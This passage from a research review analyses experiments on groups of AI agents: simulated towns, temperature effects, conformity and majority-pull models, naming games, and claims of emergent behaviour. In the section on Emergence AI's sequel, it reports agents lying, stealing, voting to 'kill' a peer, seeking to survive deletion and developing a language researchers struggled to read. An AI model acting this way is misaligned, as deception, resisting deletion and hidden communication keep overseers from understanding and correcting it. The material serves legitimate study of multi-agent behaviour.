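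Emergence AI's results don't fit well with the claim in its summary that agent societies hit tipping points, after which they either coordinate fully or collapse, rather than declining gradually. Crimes in the Gemini town increased at a nearly steady rate throughout the run, yet all ten agents survived. In the mixed town, three agents survived and continued to govern themselves. Only the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns collapsed completely, and two collapses aren't enough to tell whether there was a threshold that a slightly different run would have stayed below.

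### The company's conclusion and the sequel

Emergence AI sells software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how businesses try to make agents safe. It says in its summary that the results are not causal claims about the models, but still concludes that there seems to be no reliable way to limit agents' behaviour through "purely neural approaches alone", meaning training and instructions, and that future systems need "formally verified safety architectures". In these, ordinary software checks every action against rules that engineers have proved correct, and blocks any action that breaks them.

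The experiment didn't test this advice, because every town had the same working tools for crime and none had a verified safety system. The advice may still be good, since a program that blocks the arson tool will prevent arson more dependably than a sentence in a prompt. But the Claude town is slight evidence against it, since its agents committed no assaults, thefts or arson under written rules alone. A fair test would run the Gemini and Grok towns several times each with and without a verified safety system, and check whether agents found other ways to harm one another.

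The company released a sequel, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it had seven identical worlds, each run by different AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. During the 16-day trial, the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also looked for ways to survive being deleted and developed a language that the researchers found hard to understand.

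Barkley doesn't report how each world ended or how many times the researchers ran it, so these events show that such behaviour can happen but not how often. How much the shocks contributed is also unclear. Agents lied in the first experiment too, where nobody staged any attacks, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. To distinguish the effect of a misinformation campaign from ordinary differences between runs, the researchers would need to run the same world several times with the campaign and several times without it.

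## How much does the temperature setting matter for a group?

For a given context, a lower temperature makes an agent's next message more predictable, but experiments show that it does not always make the whole group more predictable. In Shimao and colleagues' immigration committees with assigned roles, for example, the decision was about as unstable at temperature zero as at 0.7.

Part of the confusion is that "predictable" can mean either that a group's total varies little between runs or that it changes little when the prompt is reworded. Suppose 400 agents each answer "yes" or "no" independently, with even odds. Each answer is unpredictable, but the share of "yes" answers will nearly always be between 45% and 55%. At temperature zero, if "yes" has a slightly higher score, all 400 agents say "yes". Both totals are easy to predict, but a rewording that puts "no" slightly ahead would change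 the second group's share from 100% to 0% and hardly change the first group's.

### A grid of agents that say "yes" or "no"

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) reports the most detailed test of temperature in a group. Copies of one small model are placed on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so every agent has four neighbours. Each agent's state is "yes" or "no". A program picks an agent at random, tells it its neighbours' states and asks which state it would like to have, and the reply becomes its new state. The agents exchange no arguments and have no memory.

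De Nobili tested Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B on grids from 10 by 10 to 35 by 35, at temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2, with at least six runs for each combination of grid and temperature. The experiments used about a billion model calls in total.

An agent may say "yes" because its neighbours do or because the model prefers that word. To separate the two, De Nobili counted how often agents said "yes" for each mix of neighbours and fitted this equation:

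$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2(h + Jk)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of "yes", and $k$ is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", which runs from −4 to 4. The bias $h$ is the model's tendency toward one answer regardless of its neighbours, and $J$ is the influence of a single neighbour. If $J$ is zero, the agents have no effect on one another's answers.

Llama had the strongest pull of the three models, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, and a bias toward "yes" of about 2.8. With these values, an agent with evenly split neighbours says "yes" 99.6% of the time, and an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still says "yes" 94% of the time. The grid is almost unanimous, and it would be even if the agents had never read one another's answers. The bias was much larger than the pull in all three models, and De Nobili concludes that such a consensus is a single agent's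 opinion repeated many times.

De Nobili proposes using the ratio $h/J$, about 8 for Llama, to measure how far to trust a consensus, and suggests that agreement is informative only when the ratio is around one or less. This is doubtful for two reasons. Four neighbours that agree have four times the influence of one, so they cancel half of Llama's bias and would outweigh the bias at any ratio below 4. More importantly, agents that copy their neighbours also end up agreeing, and copying adds no information. Agreement is better evidence when agents judge separately and make different mistakes. The ratio helps show where a consensus came from, but a low ratio is not a reason to trust the consensus.

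### Why the models have no common critical temperature

Physicists use the same equation for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom on a grid points up or down. In this model, $J$ is the tendency of neighbouring atoms to line up, and $h$ is an outside magnetic field. With no field, the model has a phase transition, an abrupt change in the state of the whole system at a critical value. The atoms line up across the entire grid only when the pull is above about 0.44. With a field, there is no critical value, and the alignment fades smoothly as the magnet gets hotter.

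Raising the temperature shrinks every score gap, including the gap that comes from the model's own preference, so it weakens both the pull and the bias. If a model had no bias, only the pull would weaken, and the grid might have a critical temperature like a magnet's. De Nobili found that the pull and the bias fade at rates that differ between models, so each model loses its agreement at a different temperature. The fluctuations in the group's average answer peaked at temperatures near 0.2 for Phi-4-mini, between 0.4 and 0.5 for Llama, and between 1.0 and 1.2 for Mistral.

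At a temperature of 0.5, the Phi-4-mini agents would be fairly close to an even split and the Mistral agents almost unanimous. Advice such as "keep the temperature below 0.5" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the model. It may also need to specify the prompt, because De Nobili reports that other wordings dramatically changed the balance between pull and bias in early tests.

### How a fading bias imitates a phase transition

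A group can seem to have a phase transition even if its agents never influence one another. Suppose every agent ignores its neighbours and scores "yes" one point above "no". The alignment $m$ is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. Physicists measure fluctuations by multiplying the variance of $m$ by the number of agents and dividing by the temperature $T$. For independent agents, this equals $(1-m^2)/T$.

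| Temperature | Share of "yes" | Alignment | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 0.65 | 82% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.47 |

As the temperature rises, the group moves from unanimity towards an even split, and its fluctuations peak in between, as in a magnet. If "yes" had a larger lead, the peak would come at a higher temperature, but the alignment there would still be about 0.65. Phi-4-mini fits this well, with a pull close to zero at every temperature and an alignment of about 0.65 at the peak.

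But in a real phase transition, the peak also grows with the size of the grid. Doubling the side of an Ising grid multiplies the peak by $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. For Phi-4-mini, De Nobili measured an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13, which matches the Ising model even though the agents seemed not to respond to one another. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence and attributes it to how quickly the bias fades.

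A fading bias can't be the whole explanation, because $(1-m^2)/T$ doesn't depend on the number of agents, so the peak for independent agents should be the same on any grid. Either Phi-4-mini's agents influence one another in a way that the fitted equation misses, or separate runs settled at slightly different levels. The formula would count such differences as fluctuations and multiply them by the number of agents.

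Differences between runs could explain most of Mistral's peak. To cancel the model's bias, De Nobili swapped the labels in half of the runs, so that a reply of "yes" counted as "no". On the 20 by 20 grid, the alignment was about +1.0 in one half of the runs and −0.5 in the other. If the gap was the same on the 35 by 35 grid, pooling the two halves would by itself produce a peak of 64 to 77. The reported peak is about 80. The cause of the gap is unclear. De Nobili attributes it to Mistral's strong bias, but a preference for the word "yes" should affect both halves equally and give alignments of equal size.

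De Nobili suggests that a human supervisor could steer a group most easily at the temperature where its fluctuations peak. But if the peak comes largely from differences between sets of runs, it is weak evidence of how easily a single group's opinion can change. One could test this directly by switching a few agents to "no" at several temperatures and counting how many others follow.

### Where temperature hardly mattered

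*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* compared its S-shaped response curves at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The curves almost coincided for both models tested, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, on all three pairs of opinions.

Most of the randomness probably came from the prompt. If it had come mainly from sampling, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should have made the curve about five times less steep. Before every question, the program gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list of their opinions. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same list each time, but it may answer differently if the order changes. Averaging over many shuffles then produces a smooth curve at any low temperature.

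De Nobili's prompt could vary much less, because four neighbours with two possible states have only 16 arrangements. Most of the randomness therefore had to come from sampling, and temperature had a large effect. The opinion study also used larger models, which may have had bigger gaps between their scores. Repeating one fixed list many times at each temperature would show how much of the randomness comes from the shuffling.

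Five different introductions to the opinion prompt also left the S-shape intact, but they shifted the fitted conformity and bias somewhat more than changing the temperature within this range did. For some pairs of opinions, the shift could determine whether a group can get stuck on the view its model normally disfavours.

Temperature can matter even between settings that most people would consider practically deterministic. Li and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.01 and 0.10 in their pairs of GPT-2 agents, where messages from one agent made a certain class of output more common in the other. At 0.10, the share of this class rose almost steadily as the number of messages increased from zero to five. At 0.01, four messages raised the share by 30 percentage points, but five raised it by only 23.

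The dip at five messages could be chance, since each point comes from three matched runs. A real difference between the two settings is also plausible, because a token that scores slightly below the top one has a fair chance of being sampled at 0.10 but almost none at 0.01. In a larger comparison with ten runs per setting, the class was more common in the receiver than in the sender by about 21 percentage points at 0.01 and 16 at 0.10. Messages had an effect at both temperatures, and the effect was no weaker at 0.01.

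### Players who switch sides in unison

In Lore and Heydari's Prisoner's Dilemma games, two of the four models became less stable by the study's own measure when the temperature fell from 0.8 to zero. Each model played 100 ten-round games under each of six descriptions of the game, such as a business matter or a team effort. The table shows the measure, which is how far average cooperation typically was from a smooth curve, for the six descriptions.

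| Model | No messages, 0.8 | No messages, zero | Messages, 0.8 | Messages, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.043 to 0.408 | 0.524 in five, 0 in one | 0.004 to 0.058 | 0 in five, 0.098 in one |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.188 to 0.370 | 0.524 in all six | 0.016 to 0.084 | 0 in five, 0.064 in one |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.014 to 0.069 | 0 in all six | 0.014 to 0.032 | 0 in five, 0.428 in one |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.014 to 0.098 | 0 in all six | 0.004 to 0.045 | 0 in five, 0.049 in one |

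The value 0.524 appears eleven times. By hand calculation, the distance is about 0.523 if all players cooperate in one round, all betray in the next, and keep alternating. At temperature zero, then, all 200 players apparently switched sides in unison in every game. The runs were perfectly repeatable but had the worst scores in the table.

At 0.8, some players probably stopped rising and falling together. Their swings would then partly cancel in the average, so the score would improve even though each game had become harder to predict. The measure therefore can't show which temperature makes play more predictable, but it does show that greedy decoding can produce wild swings in behaviour that are identical in every run.

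Messages between the players almost completely ended the alternation in Qwen and Granite at temperature zero. Falcon and Gemma were already smooth without messages, and each became less smooth only when the game was described as a social situation. Lore and Heydari suggest that the friendly description conflicts with payoffs that reward betrayal, but they did not test this separately.

At a temperature of 0.8, messages did no statistically clear harm under the original instructions. When the experimenters reworded the instructions more heavily, messages made Gemma's cooperation less smooth in the team setting. The benefit also shrank in networks of 50 agents. Full-sentence messages had a small positive effect or no clear effect. One-word messages made cooperation less smooth in three of twelve combinations of model and network, and smoother in two. Each of these results comes from only ten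 networks.

### More words without more ideas

Kong and colleagues tested the widest range of temperatures for groups that write ordinary text. In their free conversations, four models talked for 200 rounds at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2, with three runs for each model and setting. From temperature 0 to 2, the number of different words grew about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, while the average distance in meaning between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

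At a temperature of 2, much of the text was a jumble of word fragments, computer code and several languages. Two pages of it may share hardly any words, but they can still score as similar on a measure of meaning because neither develops a topic that would distinguish it from the other. These runs count as very similar even though nobody could predict their next word.

Within a single run, the conversation generally moved furthest from its starting point at intermediate temperatures. Kong and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding keeps a conversation close to the model's most probable continuations, while very high temperatures destroy the coherence needed to develop an idea. They offer this as a description and did not test it as a cause.

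The runs at temperature zero differed partly because the agents received new names and identifiers each time. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, they differed more than the runs at some higher temperatures. Small gaps between neighbouring temperatures may be due to chance, because three runs allow only three comparisons. But for Phi-4 at the usual setting of 0.9, the estimated error with three runs is about 0.11, which is far too small to explain a fall from 0.45 to 0.02. Running the same conversations with fixed names and a fixed speaking order would show how much of the 0.45 comes from these starting conditions.

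### When users can't set the temperature

Whether users can still set the temperature depends on the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, its service returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 sets any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter's guide describes the setting as ignored. Kong and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Luna among the models they ran at five temperatures, and the opinion study lists a temperature of 0.2 for GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to the minimum.

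The temperature listed in a paper is the one the researchers requested, and the service may have applied a different one. If a service ignores the setting without an error message, a study may report that temperature has no effect on a group when the temperature never changed. Testers can check this by sending one short prompt a few hundred times at the lowest setting and again at the highest. If the answers vary by the same amount at both settings, the setting probably does nothing.

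Without a working temperature setting, testers can't switch off sampling and compare single runs on a deterministic server, which is the simplest way to isolate the effect of a rewording. Instead, they have to run each wording many times and compare how often each decision occurs. They also can't raise the temperature to find out how firm a unanimous answer is. At a temperature of 0.1, a group looks unanimous whether "yes" leads by one point or by ten, but at a temperature of 2, a one-point lead would produce 62% "yes" and a ten-point lead 99%.

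De Nobili's method for separating the pull of other agents from the model's own bias can still be used at whatever temperature the provider sets, because it needs only a record of what each agent read and answered. A tester can show an agent different numbers of supporters for each option and count its answers. If the answers hardly change, the group's agreement comes mostly from the model's own preference.

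## When do different starts lead to different ends, and when to the same end?

When agents can see one another's opinions, whether different starts lead to different ends depends mostly on how strongly the agents follow the majority and how strongly they prefer one opinion regardless of the majority. A model with one number for each tendency shows when a small difference at the start decides the outcome and when it disappears.

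### A model of following the majority

Suppose every agent in a group supports either opinion A or opinion B and can see how many others support each. Let $m$ be the share of A minus the share of B, so $m$ is +1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. When an agent chooses again, the probability that it picks A is

$$P = \frac{1+\tanh(bm+h)}{2}$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Here $b$ is the strength of the majority's pull, and $h$ is the agent's built-in bias, which is positive if the agent prefers A. De Nobili's equation for the grid of "yes" and "no" agents describes the same curve, but those agents saw only four neighbours.

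Take a group with no bias in which 75% of the agents support A, so that $m$ is 0.5. With a pull of 1.5, each agent picks A with a probability of 82%, and the majority grows. With a pull of 0.8, the probability is only 69%, and the majority shrinks. If all the agents choose again at once, the new value of $m$ is on average

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh(b\,m_t + h)$$

Repeating this calculation shows where a group is heading.

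| Pull $b$ | Bias $h$ | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.83 | +0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.83 | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.69 | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.74 | −0.80 |

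With a strong pull and no bias, the threshold is at zero, and two groups that start on opposite sides of it end almost as far apart as possible. With a weak pull, both groups return to an even split. A small bias towards A moves the threshold to about −0.21, so a group that starts with a slight majority for B still ends up supporting A.

Whether a difference between two starts changes the outcome therefore depends on whether they lie on opposite sides of the point that divides the outcomes. In the biased case, a group of 100 agents with 40 supporters of A starts at −0.20 and moves toward +0.89, while a group with 39 starts at −0.22 and moves toward −0.80, so a single agent changes the outcome. Groups with 40 and 95 supporters end in the same place, although they differ by 55 agents.

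### When a group can get stuck against its own preference

If the bias is strong enough, the group ends up on the preferred side from any start. The limit is the bias at which the other end state disappears. There, the S-shaped curve just touches the line on which $m$ stays the same from one round to the next, so the two have equal slopes:

$$b(1-m^2) = 1, \qquad m = -\sqrt{1-1/b}$$

Putting this value of $m$ back into $m = \tanh(bm+h)$ gives the largest bias against which a group can stay stuck:

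$$h_c = \sqrt{b(b-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-1/b}$$

For a pull of 1.5 the limit is about 0.21. An agent with that bias picks its preferred opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, so the majority can override only a mild preference. For a pull of 3 the limit is about 1.3, and an agent with that bias picks its preferred opinion 93% of the time when the group is evenly split. The majority in a group of strong conformists can therefore hold its members to an opinion that nearly all of them would reject in an evenly split group. If the pull is 1 or less, every start leads to the same end state.

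### Fifty agents and a hundred pairs of opinions

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested this model on nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats versus dogs. Each group had 50 agents. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 with their opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory, exchanged no arguments and did not see their own previous choice.

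For one pair, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the experimenters ran groups of Gemma 3 27B agents from seven starts, 25 times each. Groups that started evenly split always moved towards gender self-identification. When 15 of the 50 agents supported it at the start, some runs ended with nearly everyone in favour and others with nearly everyone against. When five supported it at the start, almost every run ended against it.

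The same model behaved differently on the question of "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels". It always ended up supporting renewable energy, however few agents supported it at the start. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents also had only one end state, even on the gender question. Whether the start matters therefore depends on both the model and the question.

The formula predicts which combinations have two possible ends. The experimenters estimated each combination's pull and bias from agents' single choices. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, they took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. Groups with pairs below the limit mostly stayed on that side, while those with pairs above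 it returned to the preferred opinion.

This strongly supports the model, because measurements of single choices predicted what whole groups did. The percentages give the share of questions on which a group *can* get stuck, not how often groups do. A group that starts evenly split and has a clear bias will normally move to the option it favors, even if it could have stayed on the other option if it had started there.

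The paper calls the disfavoured end "misalignment", meaning that the group contradicts its own usual preference, whether or not that preference is a good one. For example, a group of agents that usually prefers cats but gets stuck on dogs is misaligned in this sense.

### Groups that stay changed after the pressure ends

A group that can settle on either of two opinions can also keep the one it adopted under temporary pressure. In one test, the experimenters added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to the 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the experimenters removed the 35. On the renewable energy question, the group went back to its old opinion even after the experimenters had added and then removed 225 agents with a fixed opinion.

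The experimenters then changed the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 supporting one opinion to 30 supporting the other, and back again. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which one the stubborn agents had pushed before. Physicists call this hysteresis, and it also occurs in magnets. The individual agents had no memory, but each read the others' current opinions before choosing, and those opinions preserved the effect of the past.

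According to the abstract, "small numbers" of hostile agents can permanently tip a group. Fewer than 10% were enough for some opinion pairs, but the 35 agents in the paper's own illustration were not a small number, since they made up 41% of the enlarged group.

The set-up probably exaggerates the pull as well. The prompt is almost entirely a list of others' opinions, with no facts or reasons, and it asks only which side to support. An agent that has to check a calculation or read a document has other information to use. In Qian's debates, members exchanged arguments and rarely gave up their first choice. The equation may still apply to such groups, but with a much smaller $b$.

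### Small groups depend on chance and large groups on the start

The formula for $m$ gives only the average movement, and chance pushes real groups off that path. In a group of $N$ agents, the typical size of these chance movements is in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose agents with no bias and a pull above 1 choose again one at a time, as in the opinion experiment. For a start $m_0$ close to zero, a standard approximation gives the probability that the group ends with a majority for A:

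$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(m_0\sqrt{(b-1)N}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a pull of 1.5 and a start of +0.05, the results are:

| Agents | Supporters of A and B at the start | Runs that end with A |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 and 19 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 525 and 475 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 5,250 and 4,750 | over 99.9% |

A lead of five percentage points leaves the outcome close to a coin toss in a group of 40 but practically decides it in a group of 10,000. Random sampling affects larger groups less, so their final state depends more reliably on their starting state.

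*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on group size. Its agents play the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and is not told to seek agreement across the whole group.

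Running a language model for every choice would be too slow for large groups. With two words and five encounters there are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers stored each model's word probabilities for every one. A simulation can then draw words from these probabilities without calling the model. Such simulations agreed closely with runs that used live models.

A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", one of the word pairs. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" when they reached agreement, over 100,000 runs for each group size.

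| Agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% to three figures |

These figures roughly follow the square-root rule. If the probability is $\Phi(c\sqrt{N})$, fitting $c$ to the result for 100 agents gives 64% for three agents and 74% for ten. The naming game has more complicated rules than the majority-pull model, so an exact match would be surprising.

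In a group of three, whichever word gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills everyone's memory. In a large group, chance early successes for one word tend to cancel those for the other, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories has time to determine the outcome. The smallest group size at which every run ended the same way ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 70B with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

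The experiment didn't test whether large groups depend on their initial conditions, because every run began with empty memories and the runs differed only in their random draws. Flint and colleagues also solved equations for an infinitely large group and found that for some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable. Each word then has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the group ends up with that word. Empty memories lie in the basin of the winning word. A large group whose agents began with memories full of the other word could settle on that word just as reliably.

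A few groups never agreed. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed because agreement on either word was unstable. Their runs were also alike, since all of them kept going back and forth between the two words.

### Why a forecast can be right for many runs and wrong for one

If a group of 50 agents starts evenly split, with a pull of 1.5 and no bias, about half of the runs will end near +0.86 and half near −0.86. This split is as predictable as that of repeated coin tosses, but we can't predict which way the next run will go. The average final value over many runs is zero, which is a poor prediction for any single run.

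A much larger experiment shows the same contrast with agents that exchange messages. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each with its own expertise or personality. Some groups answered mathematics problems with two options, and others discussed whether they agreed with political statements. A fixed network determined who wrote to whom, and whether each message appeared to come from someone the recipient tends to agree or disagree with. In each of eight rounds, the agents read their messages, gave a new opinion and wrote a short message with one reason for it.

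The researchers then fitted an equation of the same S-shaped form to the agents' changes of opinion. It has separate terms for the influence of friendly senders, the influence of unfriendly senders, and each agent's own leaning on each question. Given only the starting opinions, it predicted later opinions with 61% to 77% accuracy. This measure weights changes and non-changes equally, so guessing would score about 50%. Predicting that no agent ever changes its opinion scored 53% to 65%.

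The equation was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurs. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their first majority, those that switched to the other side and those that stayed split. When they ran the fitted equation with random draws, the predicted share of each type differed from the real share by an average of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics. The largest error was about ten points. The simulated agents changed sides too often, but these errors largely cancelled out in the totals.

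The researchers ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, so that only the sampling differed. The four runs often ended up as different types. When they did, no forecast made from the starting conditions could be right about all four. The researchers therefore judged their equation by how well it predicted the mix of outcomes, and they say it does not predict which type a given group will become.

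The figures combine many questions and networks, so they don't show how well the equation predicts the spread of outcomes for one group on one question. Someone deploying a particular committee needs to know that spread, and four runs per group are too few to measure it well.

The network connecting the agents is one of the starting conditions, and in some cases it determined the outcome before any agent had sent a message. On one question, groups with a random network kept their first majority in all four runs, while groups with a square grid switched to the other side in all four. The researchers say such cases are uncommon.

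The paper also reports that its groups operate below a "critical temperature". This temperature is a parameter of the fitted equation, not the language model's sampling temperature. The researchers varied the parameter from 0.05 to 20 and ran the equation for 500 steps at each value, without calling a language model. The equation matches the real agents when the parameter is 1, and the simulated groups' average opinion fluctuated most at values above that.

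That means the agents follow one another strongly enough to leave an undecided state and form firm opinions. To find out what would happen at a sampling temperature of 0.2 or 1.5, the researchers would have to run the agents again at that temperature and refit the equation, because De Nobili's results show that sampling temperature can change both the pull and the bias.

### Chains of agents that lose their starting text

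The majority-pull model covers two fixed opinions. When agents write freely, the possible ends are not fixed in advance, but different starts can still lead to the same end. The chain of agents that turned 100 different strings into ATTITUDE is an extreme case.

A more natural test is based on the party game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (ICLR 2025), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had each agent receive a text, produce a new one from it and pass that on. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length along the chain. Small biases that are barely noticeable in one step can add up over many steps and make very different texts more alike in these properties.

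The pull was stronger under open-ended instructions than under constrained ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length. This fits the majority-pull picture reasonably well. An instruction to stay close to the text ties each step to the one before it, which preserves the starting difference, while an open-ended instruction leaves more room for the model's own tendencies.

One way to measure the effect of the starting text is to plot the toxicity of each final text against that of the text it started from. If the points lie on a flat line, the initial differences in toxicity have disappeared, while a rising diagonal means they have persisted. Initial differences can disappear for one property and persist for another in the same chain, so it may make little sense to ask whether a system as a whole is sensitive to its start.

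### Copies of one model that drift to the same theme

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes something similar in conversations between two copies of the model. The copies were given minimal instructions, such as being told that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Many then went on to thank each other and use spiritual or poetic language. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

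Conversations that all begin with a similar open invitation are weak evidence for an attractor, because the invitation itself may suggest the theme. Tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones, provide stronger evidence. About 13% of those conversations drifted to the same theme within 50 turns, so quite different starts can lead to the same end, though most did not in that time.

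Two copies of a model have the same bias, so neither steers the conversation away from a theme that both tend towards. Each reply on that theme also makes it a larger part of the context for the next one. A task counteracts this by continually bringing other material into the conversation.

### A thousand rounds in a small region

Kong and colleagues measured how far such groups move over long free conversations. Five models each talked for 1,000 rounds in three separate runs. The researchers turned every ten rounds of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two lists as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds.

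The researchers took six Reddit threads and had models continue talking about the same topics for the same amount of text. The human discussions strayed further from their beginnings, by 0.14 on the same scale.

The researchers also tried 13 kinds of intervention to make the conversations more varied. They mixed models from different companies, gave agents the biographies of well-known scholars, changed the number of agents and injected random material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Training a model to be more diverse did make separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense words.

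Most of this evidence shows that runs fail to diverge, which is weaker than showing that different starts converge. The compared runs had the same instructions, so they were probably close in meaning from the beginning. The random injections are closer to a real test of an attractor, because they pushed a conversation off course and then let it continue. They caused fluctuations but no lasting departure. That test used only GPT-4-mini, with three runs of 200 rounds. A stronger test would start some groups on cookery and others on tax law, give no further instructions, and check whether their conversations grew more alike.

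A single agent that kept reading its own output also levelled off after an early change, so the effect doesn't require interaction between agents. It may come from feeding text back into the context. In the transcripts, nearly all the words that were common at the beginning survived 200 rounds, while rare words became much rarer. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models keep retrieving what has already dominated the conversation.

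### Runs that are close but not the same

The runs also stayed different in ways that the small distances don't show. In a supplementary analysis, Kong and colleagues clustered each model's ten-round blocks by meaning, without using information about which run or stage a block came from. They then scored how well the clusters matched the runs, and how well they matched the early, middle and late stages, on a scale where about 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The scores were between 0.20 and 1 for runs, depending on the model, and at most 0.14 for stages.

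So it was easier to tell from a block of text which run it came from than how long the agents had been talking. If all of a model's runs had been heading for the same final state, late blocks from different runs should have resembled one another, and the stage of the conversation should have mattered more. At least one model's clusters matched its runs exactly. But the clusters were fairly close together, with an average distance of 0.16 between their centres. Phi-4 had two clusters, one mainly about clarifying tasks and the other about feedback and learning, and all three of its runs had text in both.

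Different models also ended in different places. The researchers trained a simple program on short conversations to recognise which of the five models had written a text. In the long conversations, it gave the correct model an average probability of between 72% and 99%, compared with 20% for guessing. On some themes, the models moved in opposite directions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 drifted towards collectivism and Phi-4 towards individualism. The end state depends at least as much on the model as on the interaction between agents.

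These conversations ended alike, whereas the song-recommendation groups drifted apart and ended with different favourites. The majority-pull model suggests why both can happen. If a language model rates many songs about equally, its bias is weak, and a strong pull towards the majority turns an early chance lead into a lasting one. In a free conversation with no task, the language model's habits give every agent the same strong bias, which would lead different conversations to the same end. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by measuring the strength of the bias and of the pull in both settings.

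The two kinds of study also measure different things, and a group can consistently discuss the same topics yet reach different decisions. A committee that recommends a public insurer and one that recommends a regulated market would use much the same vocabulary and discuss the same considerations, so a measure of meaning could place their transcripts close together, even though the results are opposite for someone who has to act on them.

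## Do groups of agents behave in ways their members do not?

Groups of agents produce patterns that don't appear when a researcher asks each member a single question alone. In the most closely studied cases, however, much of the pattern follows from how one agent responds to messages or to its own past, so researchers could have predicted that part by testing one agent thoroughly enough.

### What a claim of emergence has to show

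Suppose 24 agents discuss where to hold a party and all end up recommending the same restaurant. A researcher who wants to call this emergent has to show three things:

1. The group has the pattern, and has it in repeated runs.
2. The members don't have it when they run alone with the same model, temperature and instructions. If each agent names that restaurant anyway, the group has only repeated one agent's preference, as De Nobili's grids of "yes" and "no" agents mostly did.
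3. Nothing simpler explains it. The instructions may have called for agreement, or the model may have read about the same experiment in its training data and be copying the known result.

The second condition is harder to check than it looks, because "alone" can mean that an agent receives no messages or that it receives only messages someone wrote in advance. If the agent also behaves in the new way with prewritten messages, its input causes the behavior, and a live group isn't necessary. For instance, a model that breaks rules only in a simulated town it shares with other models may be reacting to provocation that would have the same effect if it were scripted.

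### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) contains the best-known claim of emergence in groups of language models. It uses the naming game from the previous section, in which random pairs of agents score points for picking the same word.

In the main version, 24 copies of one model choose among ten letters at a temperature of 0.5. Each agent sees its last five encounters and a freshly shuffled list of the letters. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group, so the agents have no reason to seek agreement with anyone except their current partner.

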